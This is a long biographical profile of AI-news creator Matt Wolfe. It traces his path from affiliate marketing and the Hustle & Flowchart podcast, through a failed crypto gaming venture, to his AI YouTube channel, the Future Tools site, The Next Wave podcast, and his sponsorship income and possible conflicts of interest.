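# Matt Wolfe: from online marketing podcasts to AI news on YouTube

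## Blogging, affiliate marketing and Hustle &amp; Flowchart, 2005–2021

Matt Wolfe, who posts as @mreflow, is an American creator in San Diego who covers AI news and products. His YouTube channel has close to a million subscribers, according to OutlierKit's *Matt Wolfe YouTube channel analysis*, and Future Tools, his website and newsletter, reaches more than 250,000 readers twice a week by its own count. He has interviewed Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and in 2024 he began The Next Wave, a podcast for the software company HubSpot. Before AI tools took off in late 2022, Wolfe had spent some 17 years online, mostly teaching people to build websites, selling marketing courses and earning commissions on other companies' software.

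### Commissions and fees

His career rests on two ways of earning money from an audience. Affiliate marketing means recommending another company's product for a commission on sales, using a link that shows the company which affiliate sent each buyer. The affiliate pays for the advertising and earns nothing if nobody buys. Terms vary widely. One software company paid Wolfe and his business partner half the price of a $600 product. In ClickFunnels Radio's *Helping Business Owners Be Seen* (2018), host Dave Woodward said that ClickFunnels, which makes software for building sales pages, offered affiliates 40 percent of a customer's recurring payments, plus $500 a month towards a car if they had 100 active accounts.

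Sponsorship is a fee a company pays to be featured in a video, podcast or newsletter or on a website, whether or not anyone buys. Easy Webinar, which makes software for online seminars, sponsored at least one episode of the podcast Wolfe co-hosted. Sponsors pay mostly for reach, so sponsorship favours people with large audiences. An affiliate can live well off a few thousand people who are ready to spend, and until 2021 Wolfe worked mainly as an affiliate. That explains choices such as cutting a mailing list from more than 100,000 addresses to about 6,000.

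### From window shutters to WordPress

Wolfe worked at his parents' shutter manufacturing company from high school on. By about age 20, he managed its operations, books and payroll, he recalled in Bean Ninjas' *How to Sell Online Products Through Content and Affiliate Marketing* (2020), a podcast interview that is his fullest account of these years. He also learned to use spreadsheets there and kept using them afterward.

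His first blog, in 2005, was about window coverings, the family trade, though an old author biography, AbeBooks' *Matt Wolfe*, treats the subject as a curiosity. In the 2020 interview he also dated his start online to 2005, but described it as freelance web design. He went on to build sites about personal finance, health and gardening. His future partner, Joe Fier, remembered the pair making "pennies" from Google ads and paid text links in the early days. When the housing market fell in 2008, demand for shutters fell with it, and the family firm declined until it eventually closed. Wolfe left in 2009, before it closed.

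He then began to sell instruction in what he had been doing. The WordPress Classroom taught people to set up websites with WordPress, a widely used program for publishing blogs and other sites. His biographies differ on how many people it taught. The AbeBooks text gives more than 20,000 students "over the years", while Wolfe wrote of "thousands of members" in his own profile on the course marketplace Udemy. Both could be true if the larger number includes everyone who ever signed up for anything and the smaller one only paying members. "Thousands" is the safer figure because neither biography defines its count.

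In 2013 he merged the business with another, Free Blog Factory, to form LearnToBlog, a name that was not tied to one piece of software. Wolfe wrote that they had earned about half a million dollars in sales by the end of 2014. That was revenue for a jointly owned company, so it is a poor guide to his own income. He sold his share in early 2015 because he felt he had outgrown the idea. He did not give the price.

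Wolfe's next venture, Multiply Authority, taught people to build a brand and an audience around their own expertise. It had a free podcast, Authority Insider, and a "mastermind", a group whose members advise one another, which included personal access to Wolfe. A feed listed on TuneIn as *Business and Blogs* carried 20 episodes between April and August 2016, all of them posts from the Multiply Authority site. Two of the episode descriptions use the name Authority Insider, and a third uses Beyond The Hype. Wolfe interviewed copywriters, email marketers and software makers. One episode reused a conversation with the blogger Pat Flynn that he had recorded for a paid course that came to nothing. In the solo episodes he described how he ran a content marketing agency, which writes and publishes material for clients, and in July 2016 he discussed it alongside his affiliate strategy. He was therefore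 already working both for clients and for commission before he and Fier started the show that made their names.

### Joe Fier and Evergreen Profits

Fier and Wolfe were both guitarists who met through friends in the local band scene, and Fier took an office job at the shutter company. Outside work, they read the business writers Tim Ferriss and Ramit Sethi and started blogs. Fier recalled in Truth, Lies and Work's *When to Say Goodbye* that they filmed themselves in Wolfe's garage at weekends, repeating what they had just learned about marketing. Wolfe dates the partnership to 2007, and by 2011 they were using the name Evergreen Profits. They did not work together continuously. Wolfe built LearnToBlog with other people, and the two men have said that they stopped working together and resumed several times.

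Accounts agree closely that Fier handled clients, customers, guests and the marketing plans for individual businesses, while Wolfe handled systems, advertising and data, and tested which of two headlines or buttons sold more. In *How to Build Authority and Systemize Your Business*, Glaveski introduced Fier as the creative half, with a background in video editing, and Wolfe as fanatical about reusing content. According to Fier, the title Hustle & Flowchart came from this difference in temperament.

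As an agency, Evergreen Profits helped online publishers find readers and built automated sequences of pages and emails that turned visitors into customers. It is hard to say how much money this made. In October 2018, ClickFunnels Radio introduced Wolfe and Fier as having generated over $100 million for themselves and their clients. A year later, Fier's biography in *How You Can Build Your Audience From Nothing with Joe Fier* (2019) credited his work for clients with over $50 million. These promotional totals probably consist largely of other companies' sales, and they may not measure the same thing. Wolfe gave a better sense of scale in 2020, when he said he thought $10,000 a month would make him and Fier financially free, and that they had passed that amount and were putting the surplus back into the business.

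### Giving up clients for commissions

A failed pitch turned Wolfe and Fier against agency work. They recalled in The Mentors' *The Systems And Habits Of Digital Marketers* that they had offered to run all the content for a software company for $5,000 a month. The owner tried to bargain them down, and they dropped the deal because it would have left them too little profit. A couple of months later, the same company opened an affiliate programme that paid 50 percent on a $600 product. Wolfe and Fier signed up and did the work they had pitched. Within three months, they said, the owner was paying them about $40,000 a month.

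At $300 a sale, $40,000 a month meant roughly 133 sales, and 17 would have matched the $5,000 fee the owner had refused to pay. They doubted they had ever spent more than about $5,000 a month on advertising, so even at that level about $35,000 remained before wages and other expenses. The owner kept the other half of each sale and risked nothing on marketing that might not work. But if he had hired them and they had sold as many copies, he would have paid them $5,000 instead of $40,000.

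The method was simple but laborious. They bought the software, used it in their own business, and made a tutorial, usually a video with a blog post, for every question they saw customers ask. With the owner's permission, they bought Google ads on searches for the product's name, and they also advertised on searches for its competitors' names. On Facebook they showed ads only to people who had already visited their pages. Over time, unpaid search results brought in the most visitors. Their timing was lucky, because hardly anyone else was writing about the product yet and their pages rose to the top within weeks. An affiliate who started a year later would have found those places taken. They also chose which success to describe, so it is unlikely to represent an average month.

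Wolfe and Joe Fier took years to give up their agency work for affiliate marketing. DigitalMarketer's *Podcasting and Discovering New Marketing Channels with Joe Fier and Matt Wolfe* describes a sudden change in which they fired their clients, became affiliates for those clients' products and multiplied their income by five, but the software company in the story had never hired them. ClickFunnels Radio was already calling them "the anti-agency" in 2018, and in June 2019 they went on Operation Agency Freedom to explain why they had left the traditional agency model. When Wolfe reviewed his working hours at the end of 2019, however, agency clients were still taking up some of his time.

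### How the podcast made money

Wolfe dates Hustle & Flowchart to January 2017, which fits the show's archive, where episodes appear nearly every week in the second half of that year (Hustle & Flowchart, 2017). The pair had already tried two other podcasts. The Online Income Podcast lasted three episodes in 2010, and the Evergreen Wisdom Podcast lasted about 15 in 2011. Wolfe spoke ruefully about this in a joint episode with SuperFastBusiness, the podcast of the Australian business coach James Schramko. He said that around 70 downloads a day could put a show in the top ten of the business charts in 2010, but when he spoke, 1,000 a day would not get it into the top 200. Nobody knew the pair in 2010, but by 2017 they had a mailing list and could announce the new show to tens of thousands of subscribers.

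Most episodes were interviews of an hour or more with people who sold things online, including advertising specialists, authors, and founders such as Ankur Nagpal of the course platform Teachable. Between interviews, the hosts recorded "therapy sessions" without a guest. A few episodes in late 2017 covered Bitcoin and blockchains, long before the show switched entirely to crypto.

Wolfe said that meeting people was the main reason to have a podcast. He and Fier often invited the maker of a product, discussed it on air and put their affiliate link in the episode notes. The guest then shared the episode with their own followers. These contacts could also lead to business much later. Paul Clifford, a software maker, was a guest on Wolfe's 2016 podcast. By 2020 Wolfe was promoting Clifford's program Designrr because the two had become friends, even though its commission was below his usual minimum.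 The founder of Easy Webinar appeared in November 2017, and his company was later a sponsor.

To find listeners, the hosts appeared on any other podcast that would have them and bought small banner ads inside podcast apps. In February 2020 Wolfe said the show was getting about 50,000 downloads a month and had reached nearly half a million since its launch. From 2019 the main show came out twice a week, and an employee made short clips from it for a daily spin-off, Hustle and Flowshorts.

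Listeners couldn't be identified from downloads, so the next step was to collect their email addresses. A note-taker listened to every episode and wrote three or four pages on the tactics and products it covered. For two weeks, listeners could get these notes free by signing up with an email address. The notes then went into a members' area. Paying members received each month's notes as a printed newsletter by post, along with access to a private community and new training. Wolfe thought this subscription was probably the largest source of direct income from the podcast.

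Affiliate sales brought in more, and Wolfe and Fier used the podcast to work out which products to advertise to each visitor. Someone who opened a page about webinars, for example, got a tracking cookie in their browser and then saw ads for webinar software on Facebook and across Google's advertising network. The two men promoted six or seven products at a time. They had to use a product themselves, it had to have enough features for a series of tutorials, and it should pay at least $75 a sale, since a smaller commission would not cover the advertising. People with questions could reach the team through a chat window, and sometimes the answer was a short video recorded for them.

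Wolfe gave some figures for this in a second joint episode with SuperFastBusiness, in 2019. The business was earning about $35 for every person who joined its email list, and could buy new sign-ups through Facebook and Google for $5 to $10 each. The $35 appears to be an average over everyone on the list, including listeners who had joined without seeing an ad, and a stranger who clicked an ad was probably worth less. Wolfe stopped writing to people who never opened his emails because they earned the business nothing. His latest message had gone to 5,924 people, and the share who opened and clicked was rising.

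At the end of 2019 the partners logged their work in half-hour blocks for six weeks and compared the log with their revenue. Affiliate marketing brought in about 80 percent of the income for 20 percent of the effort, while course customers and agency clients took up most of the remaining time. They decided to keep the podcast and the affiliate products and phase out most of their courses, including Perpetual Audience Growth, a course on advertising, and The Affiliate Promotion Engine. They also planned a YouTube channel of tutorials and reviews. Wolfe admitted that they had never taken video seriously, although they had hosted about 15 YouTube experts on the podcast.

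He also correctly predicted that they would soon be adding things again, as they did every year. PodHacker was a membership that taught people to grow a podcast, make money from it, meet influential guests and negotiate shares in other companies, with an outside expert each month. In Hustle and Flowchart's *Therapy Session*, an episode about the launch, Wolfe said the idea was to earn the whole year's money in the first quarter and spend the other three looking after members. Enrolment was open for a limited time, and the show notes included an appeal to listeners to hurry. This was close to a sales method he had called "bizarre" when talking to Schramko, though he was then complaining mainly about the strain and the bonuses paid to affiliates. The lessons on company shares were just as awkward, because he had told Schramko that the pair's own recent acquisitions were almost more of a nuisance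 than a blessing.

PodHacker sold, and Fier thought it did well, but not fast enough for either of them. Wolfe lost interest, and Fier, who wanted to keep building the podcast business, was frustrated. They turned to crypto together instead, and the partnership ended in October 2022.

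## The turn to crypto, then to AI, 2021–2023

After PodHacker and before AI took off, Wolfe rebuilt his business around crypto, but the venture failed after about a year. He tends to skip it when he tells his story. In Creators on Air's *AI and the future of the creator economy with Matt Wolfe*, an interview from mid-2023, he went straight from WordPress tutorials and podcasting tools to AI, and mentioned crypto only as a subject that online platforms had turned against.

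### From marketing to NFTs

On 30 September 2021 Wolfe and Fier released an interview with Joel Comm, a veteran internet marketer who had moved into crypto. Much of it concerned NFTs (non-fungible tokens), which are records that mark ownership of digital items, such as a picture or a sword in a game. These records are kept on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. When the pair re-released the episode in June 2022, they wrote in the notes to Hustle & Flowchart that it had completely changed the course of their careers. But according to their original notes, which appear in Metacast's *Joel Comm* (2021), they had been looking for someone to talk to about crypto for a while. They were also already exploring it outside the podcast, so Comm probably pushed them in a direction they were already going.

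Less than three weeks later, Wolfe announced the new direction in a 17-minute solo episode of Hustle & Flowchart, *We Can't Ignore This Anymore And Neither Should You* (2021). His subject was web3, a label for online services built on blockchains, including crypto games and NFTs. A guest had explained the idea on the show in 2017, but the hosts had not known what to do with it beyond buying some cryptocurrency. According to the episode notes, web3 was only months from becoming the normal way to do things. "Web 3 will be where almost all future financial opportunities will lie," Wolfe said. Web3 did not become the norm within months, and his timing was poor because the price of Bitcoin peaked in November 2021 and then fell for a year.

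By December the hosts wondered in the notes to Hustle & Flowchart (2021) whether they had moved too fast for their listeners. They went back to basics with an overview, a glossary and an episode on scams. Wolfe had a personal reason to be enthusiastic, because he had bought a domain name from the Ethereum Name Service, which later surprised its customers with a free handout of tokens (an "airdrop") worth thousands of dollars.

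That month they also combined PodHacker with the community of another podcasting coach, Adam Schaeuble, because they did not want to run it alone. In the year's last episode, they said they had "burned the ships" and had no choice but to succeed. Fier later told Truth, Lies and Work that they had "basically turned off everything else" in the business. If he meant this literally, they gave up the affiliate promotions that had been their main income.

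### Hard Fork Gaming

After a month of repeats in January 2022, Wolfe and Fier told listeners that they were now "all-in on gaming". Their new company, Hard Fork Gaming, took its name from the term for a rule change that can split a blockchain in two. The podcast kept its name, Hustle & Flowchart, but for a time had the subtitle "Web3 and The Creator Economy", and its description promised investors "early alpha", meaning tips. In April the hosts introduced a third partner in the company, who went by Crypto Buffalo on Hustle & Flowchart (2022).

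The hosts were most interested in play-to-earn games, which reward players with tokens or NFTs that they can sell. Many required players to own an NFT before they could start, so investors formed "guilds" that bought the NFTs and lent them out for a share of the winnings. The hosts were enthusiastic about guilds and interviewed a co-founder of one of the largest, Avocado Guild. They also invited the makers of new games to explain how players could earn money and how listeners could buy tokens early. But in one episode of Hustle & Flowchart, a guest went through the problems that were already slowing play-to-earn games down.

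The show soon attracted well-known guests, including Justin Kan, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, who appeared early in 2022, and David Wurtz, a co-founder of Google Drive, who had appeared by June. Both had also co-founded Fractal, which helped launch blockchain games, so they had good reason to appear on a show about such games. Fier said that Wurtz later gave the partners business advice.

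The partners used a house as their studio, with a green screen and different rooms for filming. Every other week they hosted a live YouTube show with guests, games, contests, skits and NFT giveaways. By June, in the notes to their podcast, Hustle & Flowchart, they were describing the crypto market as one of the worst yet. In July they told listeners why they were "still so bullish" and began recording the podcast live. In August they announced that they were changing the format again, this time to try short interviews. The first, *The Head of Tokenomics at Animoca Brands* (2022), was a 19-minute conversation about the design and distribution of game tokens.

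Wolfe and Fier's first crypto client was Animoca Brands, a large investor in blockchain games. Fier remembered it as a $3 billion company, while the show's notes had put it at more than $5 billion. It was a far bigger name than the software companies they had worked with before, but they were back to doing client work after years of trying to get away from it. Fier did not say what Animoca paid.

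### The end of the partnership

Fier said the podcast "grew tremendously" after the turn to crypto because there were few crypto shows to compete with, but many people who had followed it for marketing advice were confused and left. He gave no download figures. Al, who interviewed him on Truth, Lies and Work, was one of those who drifted away. Al had listened for years, bought some of the pair's products and even owned some crypto, but he had to force himself to listen and took a break from the show. Losing listeners like him probably mattered more than the effect on downloads, because the old listeners ran businesses and bought the software that Wolfe and Fier recommended, while people who came for crypto games had no obvious reason to buy it.

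Fier remembered thinking in the autumn of 2022, "We're not making money here." In early October he spent about three hours writing a Discord message to his two partners. It gave six or seven reasons for leaving, including the money and the time the work took, and he tried not to blame anyone. Both had agreed by the next morning. Fier thought they had all been swept up in the excitement of meeting famous founders and had ignored the numbers. He also thought Wolfe had found the work more satisfying than he had, though both felt the financial pressure.

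Fier also said he should have stopped about a year sooner. He recalled turning his back on the old audience for around 18 months, but his message came only about a year after the Comm interview. In December 2022 he told listeners of Hustle & Flowchart that Wolfe had left the show and that he himself had left Hard Fork Gaming. He restarted the podcast alone at the start of 2023, went back to interviewing authors, marketers and athletes, and joined HubSpot's podcast network.

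This is mainly Fier's version of events. Wolfe discussed the same period when he returned to Hustle and Flowchart as a guest on 7 January 2023. According to the episode notes, the two men talked about the highs and lows of 2022 and the struggle of moving a business into unfamiliar territory. That fits Fier's account, but the notes come from Fier's own show and give no details of what Wolfe thought had gone wrong. By then Wolfe was working full time on Future Tools, his new website listing AI products. The two remained on good terms, and in January 2025 they told the show's listeners that they met for coffee most weeks and talked about YouTube.

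### AI before the boom

Wolfe had started using AI before he turned to crypto. In July 2021 he and Fier were playing with Conversion.ai, a program that wrote blog posts, emails and subject lines and had an assistant called Jarvis. They had Jarvis write questions for an episode of Hustle & Flowchart and answered them on air along with questions from listeners. In the episode notes they mistakenly wrote that the program was "essentially grabbing information from the web". Such tools ran on language models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which compose new text from patterns learned in training.

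Wolfe soon realized he could use GPT-3 directly instead of paying for tools built on it, according to Video Highlight's *I Make $750K/Month With an AI YouTube Channel*, a machine-written summary of a later interview. He made some content about GPT-3 in 2021, but "nobody really seemed to be that interested in it", he told Creators on Air. He had opened his YouTube channel in 2009 and posted videos on WordPress, marketing and podcasting, but it still had only 2,000 to 3,000 subscribers in 2021.

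Interest grew in 2022 with programs that made pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E came first, then Midjourney, whose images Wolfe called "mind blowing". His first AI video to do noticeably better than the rest was about Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that users could train to draw their own faces. His next, on Midjourney, did better still. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Wolfe's video about it became his first to pass a million views.

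### A video every day

Wolfe responded by making as many AI videos as he could. By his account, he published one every day for about a month, each got at least 100,000 views, and the channel gained 90,000 subscribers. When it passed 100,000 subscribers, he cut back to five videos a week, then to three at roughly 300,000. By then daily videos were drawing viewers away from one another, and each did better when he left a few days between them.

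In the later interview he said the channel gained about 100,000 subscribers a month for several months. This is compatible with the first figure, but the channel had about 360,000 subscribers in mid-2023, so it could have grown at that rate for three months but not five.

The daily videos may have brought in more subscribers per view than a single hit would have. About 30 videos with 100,000 views each come to three million views, or three new subscribers for every hundred views. A later video brought in 19,000 subscribers from 1.2 million views, about half that rate. The comparison is rough because some of the daily videos had more than 100,000 views, older videos also brought in subscribers, and far more interested people had not yet subscribed in early 2023 than later.

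He could keep up this pace partly because he did not fuss over quality. If he had an idea he recorded it, and he usually published the video even if it was only "good enough". A program called TimeBolt cut the silences out of his recordings, which he estimated saved him two hours of editing per video. When he ran short of ideas, he told ChatGPT which videos had done well and asked it to suggest more.

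In many of the videos, he set himself a challenge. He could barely code, but he used ChatGPT and image generators to make a playable video game and put it online. He also assembled a two-minute film entirely from AI-generated pictures, voices and music.

His thumbnails were also about 90 percent AI. He generated a bright scene in Midjourney, used Stable Diffusion to replace the face with a cartoon of his own, and added text in Canva. He told Creators on Air that these thumbnails got a lot of clicks. Later he tested them against ordinary photographs of himself. The photographs did better, so he switched back to them.

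Wolfe's advice to other creators has not been entirely consistent. He told Creators on Air that when one AI video did well he made another, and that he kept going as long as people watched. But the advice in the notes to his September 2023 interview on the Ray Edwards Show is to put making what you care about ahead of "data-driven strategies". Two months later he returned to Fier's podcast, Hustle & Flowchart, to discuss titles, thumbnails and how to analyse a video's figures in *Mastering YouTube Content Creation and Leveraging AI Tools with Matt Wolfe* (2023). He may have seen no conflict, since he plainly enjoyed AI and used the figures only to see which of his interests other people shared.

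### Luck or skill?

The ChatGPT boom explains most of the growth. Wolfe had covered AI in 2021 with the same equipment and much the same skills, but hardly anyone watched. He had also moved into crypto just as quickly, with famous guests and frequent livestreams, but it made too little money to support three partners. The difference by early 2023 was public interest in AI. Wolfe did not see that coming earlier than other people. He was already using AI writing tools in the summer of 2021, but a few months later he staked the business on web3. He told Creators on Air that he had not gone into YouTube planning to take advantage of interest in AI, and that his advice was hindsight.

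Wolfe's timing was also lucky. Fier's message arrived about two months before ChatGPT came out. If Hard Fork Gaming had been doing well that winter, Wolfe would have had much less time to make daily videos about AI.

Wolfe's experience still helped, because he already knew how to record, edit and publish quickly, and he had learned from the Stable Diffusion and Midjourney videos that AI was worth covering. A beginner who opened a channel in December 2022 would have spent the busiest weeks learning the basics. But Wolfe's years of practice had earned him only a few thousand subscribers before AI became popular, so his experience better explains why he could take advantage of the boom than why people came.

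The effect of the daily schedule is harder to judge. vidIQ's *Matt Wolfe YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) shows that by June 2025 the channel had 771,000 subscribers and was gaining about 10,000 a month, a tenth of its peak rate. By then Wolfe was publishing only one or two videos a week, so the slowdown could reflect fewer videos, a cooler market or both. A fair test would compare him with others who posted about ChatGPT every day that winter, including those whose channels stayed small, but podcasts seldom interview the owners of small channels about their methods.

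In mid-2023 Wolfe said he thought every day about what would happen if interest in AI faded or YouTube turned against the subject. This time he kept other options open. His newsletter let him reach more than 100,000 subscribers without YouTube, and his website earned its own income. He had also chosen to be "the future tools guy" rather than "the AI guy" so that he could move on to virtual reality or robots if he needed to.

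## Future Tools, The Next Wave and how the business earns money

Future Tools began as Wolfe's spreadsheet of the AI products he tried. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he turned it into a website with 80 entries. He told Creators on Air that he had found them over about nine months, which would mean he was already noting down AI products in the spring of 2022, while he and Fier were building a business around crypto games.

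Future Tools was a searchable directory that listed software by use. Wolfe announced it on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Visitors could filter the list to find a tool for a particular job, vote for their favourites and sort by votes, date or name. The site also used AI to collect AI news for a daily page.

### Choosing the tools

At first Wolfe listed almost any tool, because there were so few. People submitted one or two suggestions a day through a form on the site. By mid-2023 they were submitting 100 to 120 a day, and he had people helping him sift through them. For a long time he had added 10 to 20 tools a day, but by then he was adding only four or five, about one for every 25 suggestions.

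He judged programs by whether he had seen the same use before. He listed the first ten or so programs that wrote articles for search engines and rejected later ones. He also left out most new image generators because they were just Stable Diffusion with a different interface. But he accepted programs that showed people how they would look with another haircut or in other clothes because the use was new, even though the technology was old by the field's standards, which he put at three months.

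This kept out copies, but it favoured whoever came first. An eleventh article-writing tool might have been better than the first ten, and Wolfe would probably still have rejected it. But he could judge novelty from a short description, whereas to judge quality he would have had to use each product, and nobody could properly try 100 a day.

The directory ranked well in search results. By July 2024 it had almost a million visitors a month, according to the notes for Hustle & Flowchart's *Building a Media Empire with AI* (2024), one of Wolfe's return visits to his old podcast. He had also received offers for the site because its database of tools was valuable.

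By 2026 Wolfe was moving away from the directory. According to the "About" page of Future Tools, people had stopped browsing such sites and were asking AI assistants which tools to use, so the site would focus on news, reviews and a short list of tools that its staff would tell a friend to pay for. The page says "Taste beats completeness" and that a ranked list of 20 tools someone has used is better than a database of 40,000.

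The explanation is plausible, since a site that relies on search for its visitors could lose many of them when people ask a chatbot instead. The new approach also resembles Wolfe's affiliate work with Fier, when they promoted only a few products they used themselves. A short list of tools worth paying for is a good place for affiliate links, so the change suits the business as well as the reader.

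### How the news gets made

One of the two ways Wolfe follows AI news is through Feedly, a reader that gathers new posts from the blogs of companies such as Google and Microsoft. It also searches thousands of other sites for AI stories and learns from his choices what to leave out. He was using it by mid-2023.

He explained the other in an interview for 1of10 Media's *1of10 Podcast*, a show about succeeding on YouTube. According to Video Highlight's summary, Wolfe opened a Gmail account and used it only to subscribe to AI newsletters. Every eight hours n8n, a program that links other programs, collects the unread emails, marks them as read and joins them into one long document. It sends the document to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can take in very long texts, with a prompt for a bulleted list of the news. It then prompts Gemini for the tools and sponsors that the newsletters mentioned.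 The results go into a new WordPress document.

The list of sponsors shows which companies are paying to reach people interested in AI. That is useful to someone who sells the same kind of advertising, but it has little to do with reporting.

Newsletters can run a day behind, so Wolfe relies on Feedly for speed and on the summaries to catch anything he missed. The summaries are less useful for checking whether a story is true, because if five newsletters repeat the same mistake, Gemini will probably repeat it too, and Wolfe or his staff have to spot it.

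According to the Future Tools "About" page, AI writes summaries on the site, but a person approves every news item and every recommended tool. Wolfe described much the same process to 1of10, saying that the automation service Make.com adds news and tools and someone reviews them before publication. The site also advertises thousands of "hand-added" tools, a description that fits its early years better than the later process.

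Wolfe reads the news himself and records his videos, then producers and editors finish them. In January 2025 he told Hustle & Flowchart that he streamed live on Mondays, published a video on any subject he liked on Wednesdays and covered the week's news on Fridays. Short clips, mostly cut from the longer videos and streams, went out every day.

In the same interview, he described small programs he had built for himself with Cursor, an AI coding tool. One produced a transcript and suggested titles and thumbnails when he dropped a finished video onto it. He cancelled an editing program that cost about $30 a month and that he had used only for transcripts. Another of his programs converted downloaded images into a format his video editor accepted and kept them small enough for YouTube thumbnails.

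In 2023 Wolfe still wrote the newsletter himself. He asked ChatGPT to check the spelling, grammar and readability, threw out any wording he would never use, and ended each issue with a note that a human had written 95 percent of it.

### Smooth Media and the audience

Smooth Media, a company that works with creators, now helps Wolfe with the newsletter and sponsors. Kinsey, its cofounder and head of content, recalled in *Two years of building the future* that the work began after one colleague found Wolfe's channel and another messaged him on Twitter. The article is undated, but it puts the channel at over 745,000 subscribers, a number the channel reached in about spring 2025. Smooth therefore probably started working with him in spring 2023, soon after his burst of daily videos.

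Smooth reworked the newsletter's format and helped Wolfe publish it twice a week. It also developed a strategy for selling sponsorships without slowing him down, and coordinates his videos, emails and social media posts. Kinsey wrote the article to celebrate a client, so it is more reliable on what Smooth does than on how well that works.

The newsletter had nearly 200,000 readers when Kinsey wrote, almost twice as many as in mid-2023, and the site now lists more than 250,000, though probably not all of them read each issue. In 2024 Wolfe was aiming for 35 to 40 percent of recipients to open an email, or 87,500 to 100,000 people on a list of 250,000. To keep that share up, he had stopped writing emails mainly to get people to click and buy. He put the most important news at the top, in the email itself, and the sponsor's message after it.

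The YouTube channel had over 780,000 subscribers in July 2025, the latest dated count, according to a podcast description in Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of matt wolfe*. If the channel kept growing at that summer's pace, it would have around 950,000 by December 2026, which fits OutlierKit's figure.

### The Next Wave

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, launched The Next Wave in 2024 as a podcast and YouTube channel for business leaders. In *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer*, HubSpot promised them practical advice on using AI every Tuesday, in 40 minutes or less. Wolfe hosted the show with Nathan Lands, who founded Lore, an AI holding company, and had earlier co-founded GameStreamer, a technology company that raised $10 million. Their first guest was Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search engine. The three discussed how search was changing,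 what AI meant for content creators, and whether AI companies should release their models openly.

Later guests included the heads of the business database Crunchbase and of Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions. The notes to many episodes open with a link to a free guide at a HubSpot web address, such as a collection of prompts or a list of Wolfe's favourite tools. HubSpot probably uses the guides to find customers for its software, much as Wolfe and Fier had used their free episode notes.

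The hosts changed in the show's last months. According to the dated episode list in Play Podcasts' *The Next Wave*, Maria Gharib, an AI writer who also makes a newsletter, was presenting episodes by November 2025, some with Wolfe and some without. Lands presented his last listed episode, released on 30 December 2025, alone. Joe Fier, Wolfe's former partner, appeared as a guest on 3 February 2026 and was presenting the show with him two weeks later. They made six episodes in a row, most of them more than an hour long.

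The sixth, on 25 March 2026, is the last on both Play Podcasts and HubSpot's *The Next Wave* listing on Apple Podcasts. Play Podcasts still listed it as the newest episode two months later, so the weekly show had stopped for at least that long. The closing segment is titled "Farewell and Thank You", but that may be just the usual goodbye, and the notes don't mention the show ending. The show's description still names Wolfe and Lands as hosts. HubSpot appears to have stopped making the show in spring 2026, though it is unclear whether for good.

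### Where the money comes from

Wolfe gave his fullest account of his income in the 1of10 interview. He probably recorded the undated interview in autumn 2025, since he talked about Sora 2, which OpenAI released at the end of that September, and about using Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose successor Google released in November.

About 60 percent of his revenue came from sponsorship. He sells it in bundles, which might combine places in a video, the newsletter and the website. This gives him more room to negotiate, because he can lower the price of one part to sell the rest. The other 40 percent included affiliate commissions and the share of advertising income that YouTube pays him, but Video Highlight's summary does not break it down further. Sponsorship had replaced affiliate commissions as his main source of income since his years with Fier.

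His best month brought in around $750,000. The episode's title, *I Make $750K/Month With an AI YouTube Channel*, implies that he earns this every month, but 1of10 Media's description refers to "a single month". Wolfe attributed the amount to long-term brand ambassador agreements. If several companies paid for months of work at once, that month's total would be a poor guide to his other months. The $750,000 was revenue, from which he had to pay his staff and other costs.

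YouTube advertising alone could not have brought in that much in a month. In January 2025, Wolfe told Hustle & Flowchart how much he had earned from three kinds of video. A long one with 1.2 million views had earned $13,500 in nearly a year, while a short clip with 3 million views had earned about $400. The long video earned more than 80 times as much per view, but he would have needed about 55 like it to reach $750,000. A live stream earned $1,900, partly from viewers who paid to have their comments highlighted. He said he streamed mainly to talk to his audience.

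In 2024 Wolfe was struggling to keep up with sponsorship agreements he had made when his audience was smaller, and viewers were complaining about too many ads. He had also cut back from daily videos, which left fewer places for the ads he had promised.

### Sponsors, investments and access

Viewers complained about the number of ads, but whether the money affects what Wolfe covers is a harder problem. AI companies make the products he reviews and are also natural buyers of his advertising. Future Tools' rules are that it labels sponsors and that "affiliate links never change a ranking". According to the 1of10 summary, he also tells visitors when a link earns him a commission.

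The labels help most when the ad and the review appear together. A long-term deal is harder to follow, because a viewer of an unsponsored video about a company may not know that the company paid for one a month earlier. Readers have to take the rule on rankings on trust, because they cannot see how Wolfe would have ranked the tools if none paid a commission.

The site's rules do not mention investments. Wolfe told 1of10 that he invests in start-ups, drawing on his daily research into AI companies. He named Leonardo AI, an image generator that the design company Canva later bought; Replit and Factory, which make AI coding tools; and Archive, which connects creators with sponsors. Favourable coverage could raise the value of his investments even if he receives no fee or commission for it.

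Wolfe had used Leonardo to make the video game he showed on YouTube in early 2023. The notes for a May 2025 episode of The Next Wave, which he hosted with Lands, link to Replit, and those for a December 2025 episode that Lands hosted without him link to Factory. Neither set of notes mentions an investment. The hosts may have disclosed one on air, or Wolfe may have invested later, and because the notes link to everything mentioned, a link is weak evidence of promotion. But Wolfe could easily settle the matter by naming his investments whenever he covers them.

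The Next Wave did disclose some other interests in its notes. The notes for Adam Biddlecombe's episode on AI avatars stated that HubSpot owned his newsletter, Mindstream. Those for Fier's episode on AI copies of experts described him as an adviser to Delphi, whose product he demonstrated. Listeners who read the notes could allow for these interests, but both episodes still gave a friendly platform to someone with a stake in the subject.

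Wolfe's access to companies creates a different pressure, because the contacts that help him report also give him a reason not to annoy the companies. Besides Nadella and Hassabis, he has interviewed Mustafa Suleyman and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm and Jeetu Patel of Cisco. In January 2025 he told Fier that he was losing interest in companies' keynote presentations and that the real appeal of such events was meeting people. He now knew staff at Meta, for example, whom he could call on if needed.

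Some of the interviews were short. The July 2025 episode with Hassabis ran for 18 minutes and covered drug discovery, robots, the risks of AI and what Google was doing to win public trust. Nadella's part of a June 2025 episode lasted about five minutes and was about healthcare, according to the notes on Ivy.fm. Most of that episode was with Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft. He and Wolfe discussed privacy, including the safeguards on Recall, a feature that keeps a searchable record of what has been on a user's screen. Wolfe did raise difficult subjects, but covering so many topics in 18 minutes left little time to press Hassabis on his answers.

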